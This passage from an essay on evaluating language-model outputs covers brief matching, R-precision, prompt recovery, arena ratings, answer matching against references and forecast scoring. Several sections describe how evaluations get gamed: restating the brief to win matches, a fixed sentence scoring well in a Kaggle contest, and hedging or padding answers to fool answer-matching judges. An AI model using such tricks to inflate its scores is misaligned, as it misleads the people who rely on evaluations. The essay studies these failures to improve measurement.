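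The easiest way to get a perfect score is to restate the brief, as the third letter does, since a program that copied out the brief would be matched correctly every time. Before the judging, an evaluator can delete sentences that only restate the brief, which would leave the third letter almost empty. The fourth letter would still score 100%, because its false claim is about debt and only brief C mentions debt.

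A high hit rate is desirable only if the difference between the briefs ought to affect the answer. If the four briefs differed only in the writer's favourite colour, good advice would not depend on the colour, and judges would match it to the briefs at chance. An evaluator should sometimes hope for that result, for example when two briefs are identical except that one comes from a man and the other from a woman. If a judge can match the advice to the right brief from the advice alone, with names and pronouns removed, the model is advising men and women differently.

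### Stories and pictures

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin observed in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) that story-writing models tended to ignore the prompt and produce generic text. To test whether a model had followed its prompts, they gave judges three stories and the three prompts behind them, shuffled, and asked for the correct pairing. Each model supplied 105 stories, and 15 people judged each group of three. A new method called fusion, which trains a second model on top of a first, improved pairing accuracy by 7%. Averaging two models made no difference.

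The study also included a program that, for each new prompt, found the most similar prompt in a large collection and returned the opening of a story a person had written for it. Judges paired these stories with the new prompts about as accurately as they paired the fusion model's. Matching can therefore show that an output fits its prompt better than it fits the others, but not that a model produced the output in response to that prompt.

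Fan and colleagues needed a separate test to find out whether people liked the stories. Readers compared 400 pairs of stories, each with one from a system that first invented a premise and one from a system that didn't. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the story from the first system 67% of the time.

Developers of image generators have used brief matching for years under the name *R-precision*. A program compares each generated picture with the caption that served as its brief and with 99 random captions as decoys. The score is the share of pictures for which the right caption ranks first. *Realistic Image Generation using Region-phrase Attention* (2019) reports that scores fell as the number of decoys rose, and adds a version with 29,999 decoys. *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* (2021) uses harder decoys, made by swapping one word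 of a caption for another of the same category. These harder decoys are similar to the four briefs about the job offer.

When the candidates are very numerous or very similar, more than one may be right. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) criticises tests in which a program finds a picture from its caption, because they count every other picture as wrong even if the caption fits it equally well. Similarly, a letter that advises someone to stay for the sake of the family could answer two different briefs. The evaluator should ask people beforehand whether a good answer to one brief could also be a good answer to another.

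The choice of judge has distorted these scores too. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) reported that many models had higher R-precision than real photographs, which are presumably the best match for their own captions. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) gives one reason. The image generator Stable Diffusion processes captions with a network called CLIP, which is also the usual judge, so its scores are biased towards pictures from a related model.

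The same paper shows that a high match rate can be a poor measure of quality. Retraining the generator on better captions raised its R-precision only from 92.8 to 93.8, but the share of pictures that human raters accepted as valid rose from 29% to 48%.

Training a model to produce outputs that are easy to match has mixed effects. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues rewarded a captioning model when a program could use its caption to pick the right picture out of 100. People then used the captions to choose among ten similar pictures. They were right 48% of the time with the retrained model's captions, 36% with the original model's and 43% with captions from the web pages the pictures came from. Many of the web captions were vague, such as one that described a picture only as digital art. The retrained model's captions improved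 by including more colours and visible details. But one of them wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, and the person still chose the right picture because the caption mentioned a pink nose. The same reward would probably produce many letters of advice like the third, since restating the brief is the surest way for a letter to be matched with it.

### Recovering the brief without candidates

Some researchers try to reconstruct the brief from the output instead of choosing among candidates. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) does this from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, which contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs only five outputs, but has trouble when the brief restricts the model to uninformative replies. In *PTP* (2026), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues trained a model to write backwards, predicting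 each word from the ones after it. They point out that one prompt can lead to many responses and one response can come from many prompts. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored its brief.

A 2024 contest on the website Kaggle shows why candidates are useful. Entrants saw more than 1,300 texts, each paired with a rewrite by Google's Gemma model, and had to guess the instruction behind each rewrite. The score was the cube of the embedding similarity between the guess and the true instruction, according to a silver medallist's summary of *LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024). Another entrant's *Solution Summary* reports that one fixed sentence, a garbled request to improve the text while altering its tone, scored 0.63 when submitted for every item. A model the entrant had trained for the task scored 0.62 with one guess per item and 0.64 with four guesses joined together.

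The fixed sentence was the same every time, so it contained no information about any particular rewrite. The entrant thought its score probably came from a poorly chosen metric and from trial and error, with about 2,000 people making five submissions a day. A judge who had to match guesses to instructions would have found it useless. Subtracting a mismatched baseline (the average similarity between each guess and the instructions for *other* texts) would also have revealed this.

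### Choosing the better of two outputs

Brief matching doesn't distinguish the useful letter about debt from the harmful one. The most common way to compare quality is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a detailed procedure for AI agents that operate a computer, and the same procedure would work for letters.

A user submits a task, and two systems carry it out at the same time with identical inputs. A judge sees both results in shuffled positions, without the systems' names. The judge can choose one, declare a tie, reject both as unacceptable or abstain. The organisers discard votes on results that name a model and those cast faster than anyone could have read the results. Three people judge a random sample of the comparisons to measure agreement.

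The votes determine a rating R for each system, such that

P(system i beats system j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. In an invented example with five systems and 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu calculate ratings of 1140 and 1050 for the top two. The first should beat the second 63% of the time, but their 95% intervals overlap, so the order isn't certain.

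In this test the letter that only restates the brief would lose to the one that works out the repayments. The procedure requires judges to recognise the better output, but it doesn't require a correct answer to exist. A judge who knows little about debt might prefer the fourth letter to the first, because the fourth is specific and contains good news. If most judges made the same mistake, more votes would not correct it.

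The ratings are also purely relative. Kovuru and Jannu record "both unacceptable" judgments separately but count them as ties. Two systems that always wrote harmful letters would therefore tie every time and get equal ratings, as would two systems that always wrote excellent ones. Reports of the ratings should include the share of comparisons in which judges rejected both outputs.

Kovuru and Jannu argue that whether a result is acceptable often depends on the person who asked for it. Yet their rules count a task submitter's vote only if nobody else has judged the comparison. This protects the ratings from users who submit tasks to favour a system they can recognise, but for personal advice it discards the opinion of the only judge who knows the whole situation.

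### Matching an answer to a reference

Some open questions have a correct answer that a model can word in many ways. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, recommend asking such questions without answer options and having a second model check whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. On mathematics problems, a small matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale similar to kappa). The far larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scores for the same problems agreed with the checker at 0.26.

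Multiple choice did badly partly because the options themselves can be used to guess the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In blind matching, the judge sees the options instead of the model under test, and could use the same clues. An evaluator who borrows ready-made wrong answers as decoys therefore needs either to include a control judge who never sees the replies or to draw the target at random from the finished set.

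For the letters about debt, an evaluator could ask whether moving to another city cancels a debt, with "no" as the reference answer. The fourth letter would fail. The others don't address the question, so they would need a separate verdict such as "not answered". An evaluator can't use this method to judge the letters as a whole. If the reference were an adviser's letter that recommended staying, the matcher would mark the second letter wrong for recommending the job, although both might be good advice. Chandak and colleagues restrict their claim to questions with a single correct answer, and more than half of the questions in their two main tests did not qualify once the answer options were removed. They suggest rubrics for tasks such as summarising.

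Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) later tested the matcher itself in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They had models pad their answers, offer several when unsure, or give the right answer and then contradict it. These tricks mostly lowered the scores, except with the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, which was far too lenient in general. The tricks were simple and the same for every question, so a model trained to fool a matcher might do better.

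Khatore and colleagues also concluded that a yes-or-no verdict is harder to game than a score between 0 and 1. In one comparison, hedging changed the verdict from wrong to right on 3% of questions when grading was yes-or-no, and raised the score on 42% when it was graded from 0 to 1. But the 42% includes rises of only 0.1, and the average score hardly changed, so much of it may be noise.

A more serious failure occurs when the reference conflicts with information the matcher already has. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than calling every answer incorrect. It often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because the reference contradicted the information it had. When the replacement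 agreed with that information, a judge's accuracy hardly fell. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may be much less affected. The problem still matters for evaluations with invented facts, such as made-up biographies, and for references more recent than the judge's training data.

The reference can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. On 26 correct answers that the references didn't cover, judges with only the references averaged scores of about 0.3, while judges with facts from a search averaged 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

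### Comparing outputs with one another

When there is no reference, an evaluator can still ask whether two outputs have the same source. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, show a language model pairs of outputs, such as two summaries. Some pairs come from the same document and others from different ones, and the model has to say which. The score is

Score = (share of same-source pairs recognised) + (share of different-source pairs recognised) − 1

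A judge who always answers "same" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a habit of seeing resemblances doesn't help. In the job-offer example, a judge who correctly identifies 80% of the pairs of letters that answer the same brief and 70% of the pairs that answer different briefs scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

Robertson and Koyejo found that this question was harder to manipulate than a question about quality. When they altered outputs to mislead the judge, the same-source score ranked a faithful output above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for judges of quality and 50% for guessing. There is still a hidden target here, though, because the evaluator knows which document each summary came from. The method can also fail if the systems add shared material that doesn't help the reader. For example, two letters that both copy out the brief would be easy to recognise as a pair.

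A single model can supply both outputs. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) analyses this case and warns that how much repeated outputs agree can differ from how much information they contain about the task. Outputs that agree can also be false. If a model claims that moving cancels a debt whenever it receives brief C, its letters for that brief will be consistent and distinctive even though the claim is wrong.

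### Forecasts as delayed targets

A forecast is about something definite that nobody knows yet. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) makes a similar distinction between personal preferences, which have no correct answer, and events in the far future, which are only difficult to observe. Until the event happens, an evaluator has to use methods that don't need the answer.

*Peer prediction* is one way to score outputs that have no hidden target. In the version used in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), an answer scores highly if it helps a second model predict what a third will say. The method assumes that people who understand a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while people who don't understand it can't predict what someone better informed will say. When the answer is a forecast, this method rewards knowing what other forecasters think, even though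 they may all be wrong.

Blind matching can begin before the event. Suppose a model writes a page in January about which of four companies will win a public contract in June. A judge reads it in February and matches it to one of the companies. Hindsight can't influence the judge, because the result doesn't exist yet. If the model wrote only that the winner will have a strong record, the judge has to guess, whereas a reader in July would probably think the page fitted the winner. The associative remote viewing groups also had this safeguard, because their judges chose a photograph before the football match. An evaluator who uses past events has to make sure that the result isn't in the model's training data.

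However, nobody draws the winner at random. If the current contractor wins 70% of such contracts, a model that always names the current contractor will be right 70% of the time, while a random choice among four options would be right only 25% of the time. The evaluator should therefore compare a model's accuracy with the 70% this simple rule achieves, not with 25%. The test also needs many contracts, preferably unrelated ones, because a single recession could affect the outcomes of dozens in the same way.

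A model's stated probabilities can be scored without a judge to interpret them. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance for one company and 10% for each of the other three. If it reports those figures, its expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.94. If it instead reports 97% and 1% each, its expected score falls to −1.40. Vagueness and false confidence both lower the expected score, so the model does best on average by reporting its actual estimates.

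Advice about the job offer may contain forecasts, for example that rents in the new city will rise, and an evaluator can score these once the outcomes are known. The recommendation itself can't be scored this way, because someone who takes the job never finds out how staying would have gone.
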